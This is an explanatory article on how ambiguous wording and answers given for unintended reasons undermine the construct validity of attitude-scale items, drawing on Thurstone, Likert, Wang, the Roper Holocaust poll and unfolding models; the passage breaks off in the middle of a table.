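# Construct validity of attitude-scale items: ambiguous wording and answers given for unintended reasons

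## What an attitude scale claims to measure

An attitude scale is a questionnaire for estimating how strongly a person favours or opposes something, such as a war, a church, a political party or a new technology. The respondent marks agreement or disagreement with each statement in a list. The researcher uses a scoring rule to turn the marks into a number, and treats that number as a measure of the person's attitude. Psychologists built the first such scales in the 1920s. Pollsters, employers and clinicians have used them since, and researchers now give similar questionnaires to language models.

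Each statement or question on an attitude scale is an item. The construct is what the researcher wants to measure, here an attitude. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test answers. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from the answers. That inference can be wrong even when respondents answer honestly and the score is calculated correctly, because a respondent may read a statement in a sense its writer didn't intend, or may understand it but agree for a reason unrelated to the attitude.

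### Opinion and attitude

In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone distinguished attitudes from opinions. He defined an attitude as everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, including prejudices, fears and convictions, and an opinion as a verbal expression of an attitude. His example was a man who says that America made a mistake in entering the war against Germany. That statement is the man's opinion. The researcher interprets it as a sign that he is pro-German, and is much more interested in that attitude than in the words.

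The example shows how much depends on the inference, perhaps more than Thurstone intended. A man could dislike Germany as much as his neighbours did and still think the war killed too many Americans.

Thurstone knew that opinions are fallible signs of attitudes. People may lie or soften their words out of courtesy. Actions can mislead too, since a politician can show hospitality to people he privately dislikes. Thurstone replied that all measurement has this limitation. A thermometer reading is also only an index of a room's temperature, and people use it anyway. He restricted his scales to situations with little pressure to hide one's views. A church school that surveys its own pupils about the church, for example, should not expect candour. Where people do misrepresent their views, he argued, the scale at least measures the attitude they want others to believe they hold.

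None of this helps when a candid respondent agrees with a statement for a reason other than the attitude being measured. Thurstone gave the example of a scale of pacifism and militarism that contains the statement that war is an incentive to inventive genius. A reader may endorse this simply as a fact, and the endorsement is then no evidence of the reader's feelings towards war. Thurstone held that a statement is useless to the extent that people accept or reject it because of anything other than the attitude.

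### From statements to a score

In Thurstone's method, the researcher first chooses a single line along which people can differ by degree, such as from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism. This excludes many statements. For example, "Prohibition has increased the use of tobacco" is an opinion about prohibition, but it does not place anyone on a line from complete freedom to drink to a complete ban.

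The researcher then gathers 100 to 150 statements, edits them down to 80 or 100, and asks 200 or 300 people to sort them into eleven piles, from one extreme to the other. These judges decide how militaristic or pacifistic each statement is, regardless of their own views. The scale value of a statement is the point below which half of the judges place it. The researcher removes statements that the judges scatter too widely and statements that people seem to endorse for irrelevant reasons, then keeps 20 or 30 that are spread evenly along the scale. Respondents tick every statement they agree with, and a person's score is the average scale value of the ticked statements.

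On a scale from 0 (pacifist) to 11 (militarist), a respondent who ticks statements with values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 gets a mean score of 2.0, which indicates a firm pacifist. If the judges had put the statement about inventive genius at 9.2, and the same respondent also ticked it because they knew some history, the score would rise to 3.8 even though their attitude to war had not changed.

The judges cannot prevent this by sorting carefully, because they report only which attitude a statement seems to express, not why a particular respondent will endorse it. Thurstone also had to assume that pacifists and militarists would sort the statements in much the same way, and he proposed to test the assumption by building the scale twice, once with each group as judges.

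In 1932 another American psychologist, Rensis Likert, published a simpler method that doesn't need the judges. Respondents mark how much they agree with each item, commonly on five steps from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and the researcher adds up the numbers. Ten items give a total between 10 and 50. Some items are forward-keyed, so agreement counts towards the construct. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against it, so the researcher subtracts the number marked from 6 before adding. Most attitude questionnaires today use some version of this method.

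Likert's method needs no scale values, only a decision about which direction each item is scored in. An answer given for an unintended reason therefore counts fully toward the total. If a pacifist scores the minimum on nine items but strongly agrees with the one about inventive genius, the total is 14 instead of the 10 that the attitude alone would have produced.

### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is consistent rather than random, whatever causes the consistency. Thurstone proposed estimating it by writing two parallel versions of a scale, giving both to the same people and correlating the scores. Researchers can also give the same people the same scale again some weeks later. Most often they look at internal consistency, which is how strongly the items of one scale correlate with one another, and summarise it with Cronbach's alpha.

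A scale has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the intended construct. Reliability is much easier to establish, but it cannot substitute for validity, as an invented scale shows. The scale is meant to measure militarism, and its four items all resemble Thurstone's: war speeds up medicine, armies paid for early aviation, military needs produced many civilian machines, and war is an incentive to inventive genius. Four people answer on the five-step scheme.

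| Respondent | Attitude to war | Thinks war drives invention | Answers | Score | Score a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pacifist | yes | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 19 | 18 |
| B | pacifist | no | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | 8 |
| C | militarist | yes | 5, 4, 5, 5 | 19 | 19 |
| D | militarist | no | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 7 | 7 |

The scale measures a belief about the history of technology, and measures it very well. Any two of the items correlate at .80 or more, and scores barely change in a month, which are excellent results by the usual standards. But pacifists and militarists both average 13, so the scale does not distinguish between the two groups.

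Real scales fail in a similar way, though less completely. Clark and Watson (1995) report in *Constructing Validity*, a guide to writing scales, that attempts to measure specific traits such as hardiness or pessimism have repeatedly produced yet another measure dominated by neuroticism, the general tendency to experience negative emotions. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that high internal consistency may even lower validity. This can happen because the quickest way to make items correlate is to write the same item several times, which repeats any flaw in the first one.

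### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have given different accounts of what would show that a scale measures the intended attitude, if consistency is not enough. These accounts matter for interpreting the response of a pacifist who agrees that war spurs invention.

Cronbach and Meehl start from the fact that there is no gold standard for measuring an attitude. Going to church is not the same as having a favourable attitude towards it, so attendance cannot settle whether a scale of attitudes towards the church is valid. If church members and non-churchgoers scored alike, though, there would be strong reason to doubt the scale. The researcher can set out a theory of how the construct should relate to other constructs and to observable things. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of relations a nomological network, and the researcher tests predictions drawn from it against the scores.

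In their imaginary example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might equally measure academic ambition. The researcher then finds that high scorers seem tense to their fraternity brothers and think less efficiently under electric shock, and that the scores are almost unrelated to vocational aims. These findings fit anxiety but not ambition.

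The same reasoning can sometimes give a numerical estimate of validity. Suppose that creativity, by definition, is independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of .40 is .16, so at least 16 per cent of the consistent variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, the researcher can tentatively estimate that at least 36 per cent of the variation reflects creativity. The estimated range is then 36 to 84 per cent, which is wide but more useful than saying only that the test is valid.

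On this account, the researcher cannot detect a single pacifist who agrees with an item for a historical reason. Such people become detectable only when there are enough of them to spoil a prediction, for example by shrinking the gap in scores between army officers and members of peace societies. Even then, the researcher has to work out whether the scale or the theory is at fault. Worse, if most people who believe that war drives invention also happen to approve of war, the predictions will come out roughly right even though the pacifist's score is wrong.

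The network approach also takes a lot of work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. In the 1990s, Clark and Watson had already complained about scale developers who covered construct validity in a single sentence.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as an overall judgement about what scores mean and whether the evidence justifies acting on them. He names two main threats to it. Construct under-representation means the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the assessment is too broad, because something other than the construct also produces consistent differences in scores. In one of his examples, needlessly hard reading passages in a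 test of subject knowledge make poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Messick thinks both threats are present in every assessment, and both are serious in the militarism scale above.

For Messick, the pacifist's agreement is a source of irrelevant variance, provided that the reason behind it recurs across items or people. He would also want researchers to ask respondents how they arrived at their answers, which is the most direct way to catch the problem. But he concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", and here it depends on how militarism is defined. A belief about inventions is irrelevant if militarism means fondness for war, but the same answer is a legitimate part of the score if the definition includes the belief that war brings benefits. A critic can say that someone agreed for the wrong reason only if the construct is defined precisely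 enough to establish which reasons are right.

In the third and simplest account, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Their definition does not include correlations with other attributes. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores.

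On this account, the pacifist's answer did not measure the attitude to war, because the attitude did not produce the answer. This holds however well the scale as a whole predicts who joins the army. The account also requires that the attribute exist. A respondent who has never thought about war may have no attitude for the answers to reflect, but will still get a score.

The causal account seems the most useful of the three for explaining why a person agreed with a statement, since that is a question about causes. In practice, the accounts differ less than their definitions suggest. Cronbach and Meehl already recommended watching people as they take a test. They pointed out that if many of those who fail a mathematics test misread the questions, a low score no longer means what it seemed to mean. The drawback of the causal account is that causes are harder to establish than correlations,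 and an ordinary questionnaire records only the answer a person marked.

### Five causes of the same answer

Imagine five people who all tick "agree" beside the statement that war is an incentive to inventive genius.

- One admires war and counts the inventions among its merits. Here the construct caused the answer, as the scale's author hoped.
- Another takes the statement as a lament that clever people waste their gifts on weapons, and agrees as a pacifist. The cause is a different reading.
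- A historian reads the statement exactly as its author meant it and agrees because the record seems to bear it out. The cause is a different reason. Thurstone's courteous respondent, who agrees so as not to offend, also belongs here.
- Someone else tends to agree with statements of any kind, and would probably have agreed with the opposite one. This is a response style, a tendency to choose certain options whatever the item says.
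- The last person meant to tick the line below. That is chance.

An answer can have several of these causes, since an admirer of war may also know the history and be agreeable by temperament. If all five people fill in the questionnaire again next month, the one whose pen slipped will probably tick something else. The other four are likely to give the same answer again, and their consistency will raise the scale's reliability just as much when the answer comes from knowing the history as when it comes from admiring war.

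## Ambiguous wording: one statement, several meanings

An item is ambiguous when readers interpret it differently, as when a pacifist reads the line about war and inventive genius as a lament. Authors have a better chance of fixing ambiguity than any other fault because they control the wording, but they have to find it first.

### Eleven piles and the Q-value

Thurstone's sorting method measures the ambiguity of statements before anyone has answered the scale. For *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Thurstone and Chave had 300 people sort 130 statements about the church into eleven piles, from most to least favourable. If a statement has one clear meaning, most sorters should put it in nearly the same place.

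For each statement, Thurstone and Chave worked out what share of the sorters had put it in the first pile, then in the first two piles, and so on up to all eleven. They drew these running totals as a curve and read off the points where it crossed 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The middle point is the familiar scale value, and the distance between the outer two is the statement's Q-value:

Q = (75 per cent point) − (25 per cent point)

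Statement 39, for example, praises the church as a remedy for selfishness. A quarter of the sorters placed it below 1.3 on the scale, half below 1.8 and three quarters below 2.6. Its Q is therefore 2.6 − 1.3 = 1.3.

Statement 9 is "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm." Nearly everyone judged it neutral, and its Q is only 0.7. Thurstone and Chave later rejected it, but on other grounds. Statement 8, that the church is a good influence on uneducated people but "has no value for the upper, educated classes", has a Q of 3.6. Sorters spread it almost evenly over eight of the eleven piles, presumably because some attended to the compliment and others to the insult.

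The 45 statements chosen for the experimental scale had an average Q of 1.67, so sorters disagreed a fair amount even about where to place these. Recruiting more sorters would not have reduced the disagreement, because a larger group gives a more precise estimate of the median placement but leaves the placements just as scattered. When Thurstone and Chave went from 150 sorters to 300, the scale values of the 130 statements moved by an average of only 0.074 of a pile.

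One weakness of Q as a measure of ambiguity is that it can miss a split among the sorters. *Suggested Criteria for Writing Attitude Statements* (Wang, 1932) includes an example, the statement that birth control would be all right if only we could stop people taking immoral advantage of it. Of 63 sorters, 19 put this on one side of the middle pile, 42 on the other side and 2 in the middle, so they disagreed about whether it was for or against birth control. Yet the Q calculated from these counts is about 1.9, barely above the average for the church statements that Thurstone and Chave kept, because the two groups were only two piles apart.

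Q can also be high when the wording is clear. Another of Wang's examples, from a scale of respect for the law, is "In an ideal society there would be no law." Sorters spread it over eight piles. They probably understood the sentence the same way but disagreed about what sort of person would say it, since someone can believe an ideal society would have no law and still respect the laws of the present one. A high Q is a good reason to look at a statement again, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

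### Where second meanings come from

Wang, who, like Thurstone, worked at Chicago, drew on this experience to set out sixteen rules for writing attitude statements and five more on general style. Most of the rules are meant to prevent a few faults.

A single vague term can give a statement opposite meanings. Wang's most striking example is "Birth control legislation is a disgrace to our civilization." Of 62 sorters, 38 put it in the first three piles, 24 put it in the last three, and nobody used the five piles between. The word "legislation" covers both laws that permit contraception and laws that forbid it, so people on opposite sides can endorse the statement. Its Q is about 8, and its scale value would be about 2.2, which is roughly right for the larger group but off by about seven piles for the smaller one.

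Statement 8 about the church makes two claims but allows only one answer. Survey researchers call such an item double-barrelled. A respondent who accepts one half and rejects the other has to choose which half to answer or tick a middle option, and the researcher can't tell which they did. Wang recommends splitting the statement.

Readers can connect other statements with the attitude only by supplying an unstated premise. "Total abstinence from liquor can be accomplished only by education" came from a scale of attitudes to prohibition, and 41 sorters placed it in nine different piles. A reader who assumes that the law was supposed to produce total abstinence will see an attack on prohibition, while another may see a temperance campaigner calling for more education. Wang advised stating the attitude directly, but allowed exceptions where the inference is unmistakable, as in "Might is right"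 for militarism.

Some words are also ambiguous because they mix fact with evaluation. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* (Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa, 2025), a review of how wording affects answers, illustrates this with "generous", "thrifty", "extravagant" and "stingy". "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe someone who spends little, but "thrifty" expresses approval and "stingy" disapproval. A person who rejects the statement "I am stingy" may mean that they spend freely, or that they spend little and see nothing wrong with it.

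Wang gave pairs of bad and better wordings, some of which deal with these faults and some with clumsy English.

| Bad | Better | Wang's objection to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| "Unions are organized to protect labor." | "Unions are desirable for protecting labor." | Friends and enemies of unions both accept it as a fact |
| "It is hard on the children to have the mother working." | "Women with children should not work." | The same |
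| One sentence on the church's useful origins, its obsolescence and its harmfulness | Three items, such as "The church has outlived its usefulness" | Too many thoughts for one answer |
| "Crime cannot be deterred by punishment." | "Punishment does not deter crime." | The passive voice is less direct |

The revised statements are clearer, but some express different opinions from the originals. Many people might think a mother's job is hard on her children and still reject the claim that she should not work. The revised statement about unions is also imperfect, because a respondent could find unions desirable for protecting workers but undesirable for everything else. An author who rewrites an item has to check that the new version still measures what the old one was meant to measure.

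Wording can change what an item measures even when the wording has no faults. Widhiarso and colleagues compare several ways of asking about orderliness, including "I try to stay organized", "I wish I were more organized" and "I have never been disorganized in my life". The first is about effort, the second is about a wish, and the third is so extreme that hardly anyone could honestly agree with it. They use the term "construct-irrelevant item attributes" for features of an item's wording rather than of the trait it is meant to measure.

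The name resembles Messick's construct-irrelevant variance, which is always a threat to validity. An item attribute, however, is a choice the item writer has to make one way or another, and it may do no harm. For example, "I pay attention to detail" doesn't mention a setting. That is fine if the researcher wants to measure a general tendency, but if one respondent thinks of the office and another of the kitchen, their answers are not comparable. Adding "at work" removes the ambiguity and narrows the item.

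### Negation and the Roper poll

Wang also warned against double negatives, noting that statements like "I don't believe in disobeying the law" sometimes produced high ambiguity. But Statement 9 about the church has a similar structure, and it had a very low Q. This may be because sorters only have to understand a statement, while respondents also have to decide whether they agree with it, and disagreeing adds another negative.

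In 2006, Gallup asked Americans about a bill to prevent foreign companies from owning cargo operations at US seaports. Respondents who objected to foreign ownership had to say that they favoured the bill. *The Perils of Double Negatives* (2006), from the polling blog Mystery Pollster, reports that 64 per cent opposed it, even though other polls had found overwhelming opposition to a deal that would have put a Dubai company in charge of such operations. Gallup suspected that the wording had confused people.

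The best-known example of this failure is a survey the Roper Organization conducted for the American Jewish Committee in November 1992. Interviewers asked whether it seemed possible or impossible that "the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Anyone who knew that the Holocaust had happened had to answer "impossible". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*, 22 per cent of respondents chose "possible" and 12 per cent said they didn't know. When the committee released the results in April 1993, a third of Americans seemed to doubt the Holocaust.

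Roper repeated the survey in March 1994, interviewing 991 people in person. This time interviewers asked whether it seemed possible that the extermination had never happened, and ended the question with "or do you feel certain that it happened?" The news agency JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994) gives both sets of results.

| Answer | November 1992 | March 1994 |
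|---|---|---|
| Possible that it never happened | 22% | 1.1% |
| Not sure | 12% | 8% |
| Impossible that it never happened (1992), or certain that it happened (1994) | 65% | 91% |

If opinion had not changed in the meantime, the first wording lowered the figure in the bottom row by 26 percentage points, of which about 21 went to "possible" and 4 to "not sure". More than a quarter of the people who were certain the Holocaust happened therefore gave an answer that suggested they weren't. These mistakes could not cancel out, because there were almost no deniers to make the opposite mistake.

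However, opinion might have changed in the sixteen months between the two surveys, when a Holocaust museum opened in Washington and *Schindler's List* reached the cinemas. JTA reports that general knowledge of the Holocaust had also risen. In January 1994 Gallup put Roper's original question to half of a sample and asked the other half, "Do you doubt that the Holocaust actually happened, or not?" According to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1994), the original question again produced a high rate of apparent denial, while only 9 per cent of the other half expressed doubt and 4 per cent were unsure. Because both halves answered in the same month, the museum and the film cannot explain the difference.

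Gallup's 9 per cent is still far above Roper's 1.1 per cent, though neither question had the original double negative. Perhaps some people who would admit to a "doubt" would not call it possible that the event never happened. Roper's replacement also offered "certain that it happened" as an explicit choice. The double negative clearly inflated the 1992 figure, but there is no single correct figure that any plain question would produce.

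Burns Roper, the company's chairman, publicly disowned the question in May 1994, explaining that its writers had been trying not to encourage a positive answer. A letter in the American Historical Association's magazine still cited the 22 per cent figure that September, and Hagopian corrected it in *Faulty Holocaust Poll Statistics Misleading*.

Alarming poll results can also have causes other than bad wording. In December 2023, 20 per cent of adults under 30 in an online survey agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center (2024) put the same statement to a panel recruited by random sampling, and only 3 per cent of adults under 30 agreed. Pew's researchers think "is a myth" is potentially ambiguous and would not have chosen it themselves, but the wording cannot explain the difference because both surveys used it. The researchers suspect that many people in the first survey,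 which was open to volunteers, clicked through it for the reward without reading carefully.

### Do people notice that an item is ambiguous?

Both Q and Gallup's test compare different people, but one person may also read the same item differently at different times. In 1963, the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed that the items on which people change their answers are the ambiguous ones, because people can interpret an ambiguous item differently each time they answer it. Ferrando, Lorenzo and Molina (2001), in *An Item Response Theory Analysis of Response Stability in Personality Measurement*, cite estimates that 20 to 25 per cent of people change their answer to a typical yes-or-no personality item within three or four weeks.

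The weakness of Goldberg's proposal is that people can waver over a clear item too. Someone who worries moderately may accept "I worry a lot" one month and reject it the next. Ferrando and colleagues express this mathematically. If a person has probability *p* of saying yes on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the probability that the answer changes from one occasion to the next is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A person with a *p* of 0.2 changes answer 32 per cent of the time. The figure is highest, at 50 per cent, for a person with a *p* of 0.5, who is equally likely to say yes or no.

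In a test of this, 432 students in Spain answered 60 items about neuroticism twice, four weeks apart. The share who changed their answer ranged from 4 per cent on the most stable item to 28 per cent on the least stable. The model predicted these shares from only two properties of each item: how much neuroticism it takes before a person is likely to say yes, and how sharply the item separates people above that level from people below it. The predicted and actual shares correlated at .76, but on every item fewer people changed their answer than the model predicted.

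This is a strong result for a model that contains no measure of ambiguity. Ambiguity could still enter the model, because an ambiguous item probably separates people less sharply, so the result doesn't refute Goldberg. But it means that an item may be unstable simply because many respondents were near the borderline. An ambiguous item can also be mistaken for a clear one. A respondent who always takes "birth control legislation" to mean laws against contraception will give the same answer every time, and Goldberg's sign of ambiguity will never appear.

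A more direct approach is to ask respondents which items they find ambiguous. Smith (1971), in *Personality Assessment in Aviation*, had students rate the ambiguity of each item as they completed one of two long personality questionnaires. A majority found at least slight ambiguity in 23 per cent of the items on one form of the 16PF, then used to screen air traffic controllers, but in only 5.6 per cent of those on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). An earlier study, in which people rated and answered the items a week apart, found 15 per cent for the MMPI. People may therefore notice less ambiguity while they are choosing an answer.

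The more ambiguous the items on a 16PF scale were rated, the less well the scale's scores tended to agree between the questionnaire's two forms, with correlations of −.64 and −.70. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect a real fault in the items, but they also reflect other things. Students rated the intelligence questions as the most ambiguous of all, and Smith concluded that they had probably mistaken difficulty for ambiguity.

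Ratings can only reveal ambiguity that people notice. In *Capturing Richer Information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) let 40 people answer by drawing an ellipse on a scale, with a wider ellipse for a less definite answer. People drew wider ellipses when asked for the temperature in England without being told the month, and when counting the "cars" in a picture than when counting the "vehicles". They evidently noticed that these questions were imprecise.

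The results were different when Ellerby and colleagues asked what a 10 per cent recycling rate would become if it increased by 50 per cent. The usual reading gives 15 per cent, but some people add 50 percentage points and get 60. On average, respondents gave higher answers to this question than to one about doubling the rate, which makes sense only if many had taken the second reading. Yet respondents' ellipses were not reliably wider. Each group seems to have settled on one reading without noticing the other, so asking them whether the question was clear would probably not have revealed the ambiguity.

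### Do double-barrelled items do harm?

Nearly every guide to writing questionnaires forbids double-barrelled items, and Ellerby and colleagues found some support for this rule. People drew wider ellipses for statements such as "I like reading books and watching television" than for the two halves separately. The average position of their answers did not differ reliably, so the double items made people less definite without pushing them in one direction. However, the double version always came first, so the ellipses for the separate halves may have been narrower partly because people had practised an unfamiliar way of answering.

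A much larger experiment found no benefit from removing double-barrelled items. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* (Roemer, Rammstedt and Lechner, 2022, *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*) compared the original Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire, with a version in which experts had simplified 55 items. They cut two descriptions down to one in 29 items and used easier language in the other 26. The analysis covered 2,234 adults in the United States and Britain, each randomly assigned one version.

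The simpler questionnaire was easier to read, but it did not measure personality any better. Cronbach's alpha for the five main traits averaged .86 with the original items and .85 with the simplified ones. The two versions had nearly the same correlations with life satisfaction, health and income. The original items were a better fit for the 15 narrower traits that the questionnaire is meant to distinguish, as the simplified items fitted that structure only after substantial changes to the statistical model. The results were much the same among the 564 people with the least education, for whom the experts had mainly intended the simpler wording.

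Some of the rewritten items suggest why. "Can be cold and uncaring" became "Can be cold", which could also describe a merely reserved person. "Is complex, a deep thinker" became "Thinks a lot about things", and the new item was more closely related to negative emotions than the old one, perhaps because worriers also think a lot. In both cases the second description had clarified which sense of the first was meant, so the shorter item was more ambiguous. People also tended to agree more with the simplified items, as one would expect if vaguer statements are easier to accept.

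Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mild cases, since the paired descriptions in this questionnaire are close to synonyms. They also excluded about a fifth of the original participants for failing attention and consistency checks, which may have removed some of the people most confused by complicated items. Other studies they cite had mixed results, and several found that double-barrelled items did lower validity.

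The usual rule therefore seems too broad. Few people would call themselves cold but not uncaring, so including the second word does little harm and may help. But many people could accept one half of statement 8 about the church and reject the other. Item writers should split an item containing "and" or "but" if a sensible respondent might want to answer its two parts differently.

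## Multi-phasic responding: one answer, several reasons

A clearly worded item can still produce misleading answers. The historian and the admirer of war would paraphrase the statement about inventive genius in much the same way. A researcher would discover their different reasons only by asking why they agreed with it.

Multi-phasic responding occurs when people give the same answer to an item for different reasons, some of them unrelated to the construct. The term has no settled use in this sense. "Multiphasic" is more familiar from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, where it refers to the many sides of personality that the questionnaire covers.

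Ambiguity and multi-phasic responding need different remedies. An author can often fix ambiguity with a more precise word, but the historian would agree with the more precise "War leads people to invent things" even more readily than with the original item. To stop the historian from agreeing, the author has to change the claim, perhaps to "The inventions that wars produce make up for the deaths."

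Different reasons for agreeing with an item are harmless if they all belong to the construct. One militarist may love parades and another may believe that war toughens the young, and a scale of militarism should count both. An item becomes less useful when people with the opposite attitude also have a reason to agree. Suppose a town has equal numbers of people who are devoted to the church and people who are hostile to it, and that 80 per cent of the devoted and 70 per cent of the hostile agree with some statement. The devoted then make up 80/(80 + 70), or 53 per cent, of those who agree. Since they are 50 per cent of the two groups combined, agreement is almost useless for identifying them, even though most of them agreed. If only 10 per cent of the hostile agreed, the devoted would make up 89 per cent of those who agree.

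### The criterion of irrelevance

Thurstone and Chave checked for this fault using what they called the criterion of irrelevance. One group of 300 people sorted the 130 statements about the church, and a different group of 300 ticked the statements they agreed with. Thurstone and Chave had left some bad statements in the list to see whether the check would detect them.

People who endorse a statement favourable to the church should often endorse other favourable statements and seldom endorse hostile ones. To see whether they do, the researcher takes two statements, *a* and *b*, and counts the people who endorse *a* (n_a), the people who endorse *b* (n_b) and the people who endorse both (n_ab). Popular statements share more endorsers with every other statement, so Thurstone and Chave divided by both totals:

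index of similarity = n_ab / (n_a × n_b)

When the researcher compares one statement *a* with all the others in turn, n_a is the same every time. Thurstone and Chave therefore dropped it, which leaves:

index of similarity = n_ab / n_b

This is the share of people endorsing *b* who also endorse *a*, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

The invented counts below compare two statements in this way. One says the church is the best guide to a good life, and the other praises beautiful church buildings. Each row is a different second statement. Low scale values are favourable to the church.

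| Scale value of second statement | People endorsing it | Of these, also endorse "best guide" | Index | Of these, also endorse "beautiful buildings" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | .90 | 60 | .60 |
| 4 | 120 | 72 | .60 | 66 | .55 |
| 7 | 80 | 16 | .20 | 44 | .55 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | .04 | 30 | .60 |

A tick beside "best guide" indicates a good deal about a person's attitude to the church, because the index falls steeply from the church's supporters to its opponents. The index for "beautiful buildings" stays close to .57, about what one would expect if 57 per cent of people liked church architecture whatever they thought of the church, so a tick there indicates almost nothing about their attitude.

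Thurstone and Chave plotted the index for each statement against the scale values of all the others and judged the plots by eye. For example, they kept statement 113, which lies at the favourable end of the scale. Its index was above .90 with statements near that end and low with statements in the other half.

In statement 23, the speaker is interested in a church that is beautiful and emphasises the aesthetic side of life. The sorters had placed it between 4 and 5 on the scale, but its plot was roughly flat, meaning that people who endorsed it were as likely to endorse statements at either extreme as statements close by. Among those who endorsed the very favourable statement 101, with a scale value of 0.02, 56 per cent also endorsed statement 23. Thurstone and Chave realised on rereading the wording that a pious member naturally wants a beautiful church, while an outspoken atheist may enjoy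 the building and the music without taking the religion seriously.

They discarded statement 49, that a person can be religious without belonging to the church, for a similar reason. Believers could accept it sincerely, and people with no interest in religion could accept it as a fact. Agreement was somewhat more common towards the hostile end, as expected, but the difference was too small to be useful.

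A flat plot shows that endorsements do not follow the attitude, but not why. Careless ticking would also flatten a plot. Carelessness should affect all the statements, though, and Thurstone and Chave reasoned that large differences between statements were mostly due to the statements themselves. They also set no numerical cut-off, so two researchers could look at the same plot and disagree about whether to keep the statement.

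A more serious limit is that the check compares a statement only with the rest of the list. It can detect an irrelevant item among relevant ones, but not an irrelevant cause that affects the answers to every item. The invented militarism scale, whose four items all concerned war and technology, would pass easily.

### Volunteering a statement and accepting one

Statement 9, that church-going does nobody any harm, shows most clearly why a researcher needs the votes as well as the sorting. The sorters had found it clearly neutral, yet people all along the scale endorsed it. The devout endorsed it more readily than the hostile, but the difference was too small to help place anyone on the scale.

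Thurstone and Chave explained this by the difference between volunteering a statement and accepting one. Few devoted churchgoers would defend the church by saying that it does no harm. Someone who volunteers such faint praise is probably lukewarm, and the sorters, who had to judge what attitude the statement expressed, seem to have imagined that kind of speaker. But a churchgoer answering a questionnaire only has to decide whether the statement is true, and ticks it because they agree that church-going does no harm.

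The same explanation applies to many statements that look like good items because they are typical of one side. Pacifists often say that war is expensive, so a researcher who collects their sayings may well include this one in a scale, but a general who has to pay for tanks would also agree with it. Writers of attitude scales often collect statements from speeches, letters and newspapers, which show what people choose to say, whereas the scale measures what people will agree with when asked.

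Some factual statements fail at the sorting stage instead. In *Commentary on Rice's "Statistical Studies of Social Attitudes and Public Opinion"*, a reply to the sociologist Stuart Rice, Thurstone gave the example "Many churches are now being built." He expected sorters to scatter it across the scale because they would not know what attitude it expressed. Statement 9 is more dangerous because it suggests the same attitude to nearly everybody.

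Thurstone and Chave advised scale writers to discard any statement that people at both ends of the scale could endorse, if the defect was conspicuous. They admitted that writers would miss some. They usually found it easy to see what was wrong with a bad statement after they had identified it from the votes, but much harder to spot the defect beforehand by reading through the list.

### Rejecting a statement from both sides

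People can also disagree with a statement for several reasons. In one of Thurstone and Chave's examples of a faulty statement, the speaker goes to church for the music and sings in the choir. A devout person who cannot sing has to reject it.

People with opposite attitudes can also give the same answer to a moderate statement. A pacifist rejects "The country should have an army just large enough to defend its borders" because it allows an army, while a militarist rejects it because the army is too small. Both understand the statement, and both reasons are relevant because they reflect attitudes to the military.

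Likert's summed scoring cannot handle this, because the researcher must count agreement with each item either towards militarism or against it. Suppose a scale has two strongly militarist items and three moderate ones, all forward-keyed. A militarist strongly agrees with the strong items but finds the moderate ones too timid, answering 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 16. A person who wants only a modest defence force answers 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 19, and so appears more militaristic. Reversing the key of the moderate items would give the militarist the higher score, but it would also count a pacifist's disagreement with those items as militarism.

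Thurstone's own scoring works better in this case. If the strong items have scale values of 9 and 10 and the moderate ones 5, 6 and 7, the militarist ticks only the strong items and scores 9.5, while the moderate scores 6.

Roberts, Laughlin and Wedell argued in *Validity Issues in the Likert and Thurstone Approaches to Attitude Measurement* (1999) that people tend to agree with a statement when it lies close to their own position, and disagree when it lies too far away in either direction. Where this is so, summed scores can make people with extreme attitudes look more moderate than they are. Statistical models built on this principle are called unfolding models or ideal-point models. Clyde Coombs, the American psychologist who introduced unfolding, pictured the attitude line folded at the person's own position, so that statements equally far away on either side lie on top of each other.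 The analysis then unfolds the line.

Roberts and other colleagues later developed a widely used version, the generalized graded unfolding model. For an item with two answers, it assumes that each visible answer can arise in two ways, which makes four possible responses. In a simplified form of the model, *d* is the person's position minus the item's position, and *k* is a number that is larger for items people accept easily. Each of the four responses has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four. The table applies this to the statement about the army, with *k* = 4 and higher positions meaning more militarism.

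| Response behind the answer | Weight | Pacifist (*d* = −2) | Moderate (*d* = 0) | Militarist (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees: too militaristic | 1 | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Agrees, though slightly less militaristic than the statement | *k* × e^*d* | 33% | 40% | 5% |
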